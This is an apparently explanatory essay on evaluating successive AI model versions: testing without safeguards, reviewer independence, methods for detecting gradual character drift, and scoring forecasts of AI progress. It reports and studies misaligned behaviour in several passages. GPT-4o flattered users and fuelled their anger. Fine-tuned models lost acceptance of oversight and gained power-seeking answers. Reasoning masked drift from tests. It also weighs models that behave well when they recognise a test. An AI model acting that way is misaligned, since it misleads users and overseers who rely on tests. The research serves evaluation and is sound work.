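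OpenAI also compared Astra with older models on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It reported 42.4% for Astra, about 30% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and 22.0% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had come out two days before Astra, so this comparison shows which model was ahead that week better than it shows how much OpenAI's models had improved.

Astra achieved the highest of these cyber scores without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. Testing without safeguards is reasonable when the purpose is to find the limit of what a model can do, and Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise called for tests on models without safety training that might hide an ability. But an evaluator who tested one version with its safeguards and the next without them would mistake the effect of removing them for an improvement in the model's abilities.

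After releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the system card. Evaluators can therefore compare Astra with any later model tested on the same versions.

### Who judges, and what they have already seen

Under the current policy, internal experts assess the risks and write the report, and other staff then comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, as they did under version 2.0, so the same two people decide on every model in the series unless someone new takes either post.

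Anthropic has more specific rules for outside reviewers, who must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. An outside review is required only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one.

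The policy's conditions don't cover whether the experts used earlier snapshots in their daily work, wrote the previous report, or knew which version had produced the transcripts in front of them. A reviewer can also be independent of Anthropic and still be familiar with earlier models in the series. METR reviewed the sabotage report in 2025 and both versions of the one on Opus 4.6 in 2026, so the institution has followed these models even if it assigned different people each time.

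Familiarity has advantages, since a reviewer who knows the old report can notice when an argument has been dropped. But Anthropic said that concluding Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For such judgements, it would help to know how many of the judges had also judged the previous version, and whether the others reached the same verdict. Anthropic could include this in a few lines of each system card.

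## Detecting a gradual change in a model's character

A program can usually check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but there is no comparable check for whether a reply is too flattering. People who read the same reply often disagree. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), pairs of research assistants graded about 1,100 ChatGPT replies for eight kinds of behaviour. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.68 for referring the user to outside help, 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

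Improvement is also harder to define for character than for capability. Solving more problems is better than solving fewer, but a model can be too agreeable or too cold, and too quick or too slow to refuse. Character has many such dimensions, and there is no natural way to combine them into one score. Evaluators have to choose which ones to measure, so a tendency that nobody has thought of can grow for months without affecting any result.

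### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved sycophancy, a trait the company already knew about. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward for the kind of reply that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, the training score that had been holding sycophancy in check.

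The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good results against a vague impression, and it released the update. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

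OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But people in the user trial had preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily, and OpenAI based its decision to release HH on those results. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests and the user trial over the testers.

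This case is evidence against the idea that familiarity stops evaluators from noticing change, because the people who knew ChatGPT's manner best noticed something that the tests had missed. But HH was a single update, and the change was large enough for the public to complain within days. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the same testers would have noticed the change if OpenAI had spread it over ten updates.

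GG, the late-March update that preceded HH, is more relevant to that question. OpenAI went back to GG and described its responses as "more balanced". Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

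GG could therefore seem balanced next to HH and still be too flattering. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say whether the testers had objected to GG before its release. If they had not, they may have noticed the larger change but missed the smaller one, or noticed both and thought the smaller one acceptable.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

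### A habit that grew over several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models gradually began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

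OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. Mentions then rose further with GPT-5.4, and both staff and users noticed. A second investigation found that 66.7% of goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. Those responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the rest of ChatGPT's responses. One of the reward signals used to train the personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers without them.

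The habit had also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Staff who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately.

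In November, OpenAI had a measurement of this change and judged it harmless, which was reasonable for a single release and a trivial habit. But the company might never have made that measurement if one researcher had not remembered a few odd words. Once someone had named the habit, it was easy to count. The same increase in a habit that is harder to count, such as readily taking the user's side in a quarrel, could have lasted longer.

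Word counts from live conversations can also mislead, because a word can become more common when users' questions change. OpenAI found that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### The same name, two months apart

An evaluator can separate a change in the model from a change in its users by putting the same questions to both versions of the model. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. This was partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to work step by step.

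Kirgis and colleagues found an even larger change in character. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania and similar subjects, and had another AI model play a trusting user for 20 turns of each conversation. In October 2025 they ran these conversations with gpt-5-chat-latest, a model OpenAI offers to developers, and compared the results with a run from mid-August. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, in August, but by October the ratio had reversed by a similar factor.

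GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, which makes it less likely that the test itself had changed. OpenAI can switch the label gpt-5-chat-latest from one version to another, so the August and October models were probably different versions. The August results also came from an earlier project, SpiralBench, and the comparison relied on grades from another OpenAI model, GPT-5. Two dates are too few to tell whether the character changed in one update or several.

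Test results can depend as much on how evaluators access a model as on when they test it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, which researchers normally use, as it did in ChatGPT. An evaluator who tested an old version through one and a new version through the other could mistake that difference for a change in the model.

### Checking the test before trusting it

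A model answers the same question differently each time. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to reliably detect a rise in the share of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. Kaplan proposes checking a character test before using it, just as people check a laboratory scale against itself and against known weights.

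His test has 30 questions about self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. He also uses 35 requests for harmful help from an existing test. A separate AI model, the classifier, labels each reply as aligned or not, and the analysis compares two versions' answers to the same question.

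Kaplan uses a null test in which each version answers every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero and any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The same check can identify human judges who report differences that aren't there.

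Kaplan deliberately changed models with known weights by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 6,000 medical questions and answers. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Because any extra training can alter a model's character, he compared each result with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Training on correct answers alone lowered the rate at which one model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

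Kaplan then states the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions on self-interest, the test could detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. It gave aligned answers about 95% of the time in that setting, so its answers varied little. In the other settings, the smallest detectable drift was between about 6.5 and 11 points.

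If each release drifts by less than the test can detect, evaluators need to compare the latest release with a much earlier one. When Kaplan's test detects no change, it also gives an upper limit on how much drift could have gone undetected, so others can check the claim of "no change".

The classifier caused only 2 to 16% of the variation in these comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than improving the classifier. Seeing earlier versions also can't change how a classifier with fixed weights judges later ones. If it makes the same mistakes on old and new answers, those mistakes largely cancel out, but it will still miss changes it can't recognise.

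Saved scores are less dependable, because scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. This is another reason to rerun old versions alongside new ones.

### What an overall score concealed

Kaplan first tried a broader set of questions covering seven dimensions of character. After training on entirely harmful advice, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points, and its acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

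An average easily hides changes like these. If all seven dimensions counted equally and the other five stayed the same, two drops of that size would lower the overall score by only about 5 points, which would also have been within the noise of this run.

When evaluators look at each dimension separately, the one that appears to have moved most may rank first partly by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions on self-interest and oversight before measuring them again. With the new questions, the fall in self-interest shrank to 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17), and the change in oversight was no longer clear. An evaluator who finds one alarming result among twenty traits should repeat the test with new questions before reporting it.

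### Drift that reasoning hid

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, or answer directly. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models both ways. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the model trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
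| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning off, the model's character worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training set grew, but with reasoning on, it seemed unaffected until that share reached 90%. Kaplan trained each model separately, so they are not successive checkpoints. But if successive versions behaved the same way, an evaluator who always left reasoning on would see several seemingly harmless updates and then a sudden problem, and might blame the latest update for a change that had built up gradually.

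A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful, reasoning capped at 256 tokens still reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots or a repeated sentence with no content also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

Kaplan found that the model appeared to plot in its reasoning and then give a respectable answer in fewer than 2% of replies. He suggests that the training mainly changed the model's direct answers, because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect. Reasoning also moved every version's score closer to perfect, which left less room for differences, but that can't account for a gap as large as 30 points.

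Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so this drift could appear in a product even if tests had found none. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

Kaplan's results come from two small open models that he altered on purpose, not from a developer's real updates. The questions also looked like test questions, and two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but Kaplan did not study a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test.

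### Reading traits inside the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for drift before the model generates any text. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Runjin Chen and others showed in 2025 that some traits, such as sycophancy, correspond to particular directions in these activations. They called these directions persona vectors.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it again to show the opposite, and keep only the answers that clearly succeed. They then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

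v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Researchers can confirm that the direction v corresponds to the trait by adding it to the activations while the model writes and checking that the trait gets stronger. They then give each checkpoint the same neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved along v since the start.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a similar method with seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. They fine-tuned four open models on various datasets, some harmful, and measured the traits every ten training steps. They fitted a statistical model to some of these runs to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven measurements. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from training runs on datasets not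 used to fit it, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main direction of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Error on the training examples | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A single number again predicted misalignment poorly. Two versions of one Llama model had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two versions could be distinguished by using all seven readings together.

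The monitor rarely gave early warning. In the 24 runs where the model became dangerous, it flagged the model before its answers crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than full tests of behaviour. Once researchers have calibrated it, they can run it on every checkpoint and save the full tests for those it flags.

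The monitor's calibration does not always carry over to another model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not fix this. This second failure matters for a long series of versions, because the one a company treats as its clean starting point may already have drifted, as GG apparently had.

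Kaplan used the same group's code on his own models. With 75% harmful training data, Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level at 100%, even though Qwen's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct advice alone had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did. An internal reading can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that its character has got worse. Kaplan needed to compare against the model trained on harmless data to tell the difference.

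The direction used to measure a trait can also change gradually. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at up to 17 points in the first broad stage of training of OLMo-3, an open model. Each vector hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next, but the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. What counted as "evil" also changed, as sadism became more common in the model's answers. An evaluator who recalculated the vector at every checkpoint would be using a slightly different definition of the trait each time. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this by fixing their directions before fine-tuning begins.

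### Finding a change that nobody has named

These tests all require someone to choose the traits in advance, and nobody would have thought to include goblins. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses software to propose the differences instead. The software groups prompts by topic, and two versions of a model answer the same prompts. An AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the versions differ. A second AI model, which isn't told which version wrote which answer, scores how well new answers fit that description. Pope and colleagues keep the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

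In a test of the method, one copy of a model was secretly instructed to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in every run, for all 36 personas tested, using prompts about other subjects. These were strong, deliberate changes, so we can't infer from this result how small a drift the method could detect.

It also found side effects in models that researchers had altered for other purposes. They had edited ten facts in one model, including one about the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no test of character showed almost no change. The new method found that the model now strayed into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

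The choice of prompts limits what the method can find. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Questions about values and personality revealed no differences, but prompts to complete factual statements produced about ten confirmed descriptions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* describes a related method that uses 1,000 prompts from real conversations, which may be closer to what users will encounter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for unexpected differences in the models' internal workings and presents its findings as leads that need further testing.

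An evaluator of a long series could use such a method to compare the newest version with a frozen reference, since a gradual change will be largest between those two. If the comparison suggests that the newer model takes the user's side more often, she can write questions about that trait, run a null test and measure every version she has kept. She would still miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, such as a model that sabotages one task in ten thousand.

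## Checking the sense of pace against records and forecasts

An evaluator can measure every change in a model correctly and still misjudge how fast it is improving. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested whether people predict growth better when they see more data points from the same span. They gave 128 psychology students series of numbers that grew exponentially, meaning by the same factor in each equal period. Some students saw three numbers from a series and others saw five or seven, but all saw the same first and last numbers. The figures might cover the last five years, for example, and students had 20 seconds to predict the value after another five if nothing held the growth back.

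Students who saw more numbers predicted less growth. When the numbers supposedly covered five years, predictions from three numbers were about three times as high as predictions from seven. The table gives typical answers for one series, calculated from the equation that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to all the groups. The correct answer for that series is about 8,100.

| Numbers shown | Typical prediction |
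|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | 780 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 440 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 320 |

Wagenaar and Timmers expected this result because they thought people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers. The difference between 3 and 20 is 17, but the difference between 3 and 5 is only 2. Under a rival theory, people imagine the simplest smooth curve through all the points. That curve would give 737 from three numbers and 4,035 from seven, so people who saw more numbers should have predicted more growth.

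The finding has an important limit. Wagenaar and Timmers described each answer as

prediction = last number × A × e^(4βb)

where b is the true growth rate, β is the share of it that people take into account, and A is a general willingness to give large numbers. A perfect forecaster would have β = 1 and A = 1. The students' β was close to zero whether they saw three, five or seven numbers, while A fell from 7.6 to 2.2 to 1.9. So the extra numbers did not make students less sensitive to growth, since they had hardly responded to the growth rate in the first place. Students who saw three numbers simply had a stronger feeling that the answer would be large.

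The participants also saw each series all at once and were told to assume the growth would continue. An evaluator sees new versions over months, with no assurance that progress will continue. Still, the experiment suggests that a year of progress may seem slower when it comes in twelve small releases instead of two large ones.

Arithmetic avoids the problem. The last number in the table's series is about 49 times the first, and multiplying it by 49 again gives about 7,300, however many numbers lie between the first and last. Using an inverse measure, which falls as the original rises, can also help. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), students saw falling series, such as land available per person instead of people per square mile. They typically took account of more than half of the rate of change, compared with about a fifth for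 rising series in earlier work. An evaluator could try charting the minutes of human help that a model needs per task, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI.

### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, New Scientist reported that the model's gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Experienced testers were also unimpressed. Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* mentions a professional mathematician who noticed no improvement in his work.

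METR measures a model's ability by how long a human would need for the tasks it can complete half the time. Epoch AI found that this task length grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore doubled slightly faster in the second period, about every 6.2 months instead of every 6.6. The tasks mostly involve programming, so the measure may not reflect progress in other work.

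By August 2025, few people still used the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 was only moderately better than the newer models they had moved to, including OpenAI's o3. On a combined set of tests that Obsolete cites, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models had passed GPT-4. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* tried to compare a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with current models and struggled to find any interesting task the older model could do.

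Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to frequent releases, and Nathan Lambert of Interconnects explains the general feeling of slow progress the same way. Frequent releases could have this effect even if nobody's perception had dulled. People who called GPT-5 a small step from o3 were right about that, but they mistakenly concluded that AI had improved little since GPT-4.

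Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 did not always prevent that mistake. The New Scientist reporter compared them on two tests on which GPT-4 had already done well. On one of them, a coding test, GPT-3 had solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain of 67 points, because only 33 points were left.

Inflated expectations are another explanation. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that the earlier numbered models had been so important that the name "GPT-5" led people to expect another breakthrough. It suggests that OpenAI should have given the name to o1, the reasoning model announced in September 2024. Sam Altman had also said that the new model scared him. People's standards may also have risen since 2023, as those of Chatbot Arena voters did.

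The launch of GPT-5 went badly. OpenAI showed mislabelled charts, its live demonstrations had bugs, and it withdrew older models without warning. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question was also faulty. Mowshowitz thinks many people judged the fast version when they should have judged the slower one, which reasons before answering.

A smaller increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could mean that the step really was small. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each numbered generation than for the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. New ways of training models to reason had compensated for much of the reduction. Lower compute may help explain why GPT-5 was not far better than other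 models from the same year, but it does not show that progress since GPT-4 was small.

Many of the gains were also in areas that most users never see. Lovely (2025) made this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* seven months before GPT-5, pointing out that the best score on a test of real software repairs had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

The task-length figures are evidence against a large slowdown, but they don't show how much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from frequent releases and how much from the name or the launch. These causes probably worked together. The name encouraged people to expect another leap like the one to GPT-4, while their recent experience led them to compare GPT-5 with o3. If frequent releases were the main cause, people who had skipped the models in between should have been much more impressed than people who had used them all,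 but nobody seems to have checked whether they were.

### How to score a forecast

A vague feeling that progress is fast or slow can't be wrong in any way that a record would show. A forecast with a probability can. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score. In the form used by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, a forecast on a yes-or-no question scores

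2 × (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is the best possible score and 2 the worst. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.5.

Suppose three evaluators each assign probabilities to the same ten claims about the next version of a model, and five of the claims come true. The first gives every claim 50%. The second gives 80% to five claims, four of which come true, and 20% to the other five, one of which comes true. The third sorts the claims the same way but gives them 95% and 5%.

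| Probabilities given | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.045 | 0.32 | 0.365 |

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The evaluator who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated here but can't tell which claims will come true. For this reason, Foster and Hart (2023) warn in *Calibeating* against using calibration alone to identify experts. They divide the Brier score into calibration error and refinement, which is lower when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident evaluator still beats the one who always says 50%, because she knows something about the next version even though she is too sure of it.

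### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about future risks and technologies. They included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. On four of them, AI did better than most participants expected. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual result.

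| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 1.91 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 1.67, both close to the worst possible score of 2.

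The experts were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so neither was generally too pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule.

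Some forecasts made in 2025 were wrong in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of software repairs would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

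Lifland and Kokotajlo also cite a separate survey from 2025, whose participants expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year. The actual score was 81%. But the participants underestimated revenue, predicting only about half of what leading AI companies went on to earn.

If frequent releases made everyone underestimate progress, the forecasts from 2025 should have been too low more often than those from 2022. However, the 2025 forecasts for the coding test were too high. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the forecasts come from different people answering different questions, but the scores show no sign of a general tendency to underestimate progress.

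It is also unclear whether people close to the models forecast better than outsiders. The experts in the 2022 tournament knew their subjects but had not necessarily worked with unreleased models. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by an outsider, puts the chance at around 6% and criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that anyone could check sooner. Early 2027 has not arrived, so nobody can score either forecast yet.

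### A revised forecast is not a scored one

The AI Futures Project publishes changes to its forecasts, so its sense of pace is unusually easy to follow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

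Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By their account, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculate that AI alone was making progress go about 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

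If the estimate is right, the August forecast was badly wrong and would score about 1.84 on that question. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would fall well short of 1.7, and the August forecast would look reasonable. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

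The baseline matters here too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes development as about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Lifland and colleagues, describing the same finding, compare the pace with the historical rate. These claims would differ if Anthropic had already sped up by the autumn of 2025.

The November revision reflects what the forecasters now believe, and it could prove less accurate than the August forecast. Which one is closer will depend on what companies' AI systems can do in 2027, and people outside the companies may not have enough evidence to tell.

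A series of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster was biased. Suppose someone correctly gives a 20% chance that a model will pass a certain test by December. In four cases out of five, the model won't pass, and she should lower her forecast month after month until it reaches zero. In the fifth, the model passes and the forecast jumps to 100%. That large rise offsets the declines in the other four cases, so her forecasts are unbiased even though they usually fall.

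### Accurate forecasters take small steps

Atanasov and colleagues found that people who constantly revised their views by small amounts forecast well. If small steps kept people from noticing growth, we might expect them to forecast badly. The study covered 515 people who forecast political and economic events between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run for an American intelligence research agency. Participants could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed.

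Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters by how often they updated and how large their updates were, then scored each group on a separate set of questions.

| How they updated | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Often, in small steps | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Often, in large steps | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Seldom, in small steps | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Seldom, in large steps | 0.432 | 0.023 |

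Making small updates and updating often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no better at the start but became more accurate as news came in. Forecasters who often re-entered the same probability were slightly less accurate than others.

These results do not mean that forecasters should make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts as if everyone had moved 30% less each time, scores got worse by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates, though the average gain was tiny. The forecasters therefore reacted a little too weakly to news, as one might expect given that the students underestimated growth, but their error was much smaller than the students'.

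Both findings can be true because a forecast can change little while the model changes a lot. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete has risen from two hours to four in the last six months, and an evaluator expects it to keep doubling every six months. She forecasts eight hours in July and 16 in January. When the July figure turns out to be 8.5, she raises her January forecast only to 17. The task length has more than doubled since she made her forecasts, but the January forecast has risen by only an hour because it already included most of that growth.

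Another evaluator expects the last gain to repeat, so she predicts six hours in July and eight in January. In July she sees a gain of 4.5 hours and raises her January forecast to 13. Her revision is much larger, but her forecast is still too low. She would do worse if she made smaller revisions to imitate accurate forecasters.

The students in Wagenaar and Timmers' experiment were like the second evaluator, except that they answered once and never learned the result. Tournament forecasters received scores and could revise their views. To test whether feedback corrects the error, researchers could show people the same AI progress in either many small steps or a few large ones, ask for forecasts at regular intervals, and give only some of them their scores. If it does, people who see many small steps and their own scores should forecast as accurately as those who see a few large ones.

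There are other reasons not to apply the tournament result directly to AI. Its forecasters averaged only about two forecasts per question, and Atanasov and colleagues think that further revisions might help less or even do harm. They also caution that small updates may not indicate skill in fields where sudden large changes are common. The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, if correct, justified a large revision.

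### Writing the prediction first

An evaluator can check her sense of pace by writing down her predictions for a version before she sees it and scoring them afterwards. She should write them before reading the release notes or hearing colleagues' impressions, because once she knows the result, it is easy to believe she expected it. A colleague can keep the dated copy. Each prediction should name the test, the settings and the date, so that nobody has to decide later what it meant.

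Nadia, the invented evaluator, saw her model go from solving 30% of a fixed set of coding tasks at version 1 to 75% at version 10. Before version 11 arrives, she writes that she expects it to solve 77%, and gives an 80% chance that it will solve at least 76%. She also records two simple forecasts for comparison. The score will stay at 75% if nothing changes, and rise to 80% if the average gain per version continues.

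Version 11 then solves 81% of the tasks. Her 80% forecast came true and gets a Brier score of 0.08. Her estimate of 77% was 4 points too low, which is better than assuming no change but worse than extending the trend. She should record the direction of each error along with the Brier score, because the score doesn't show whether she expected too much or too little.

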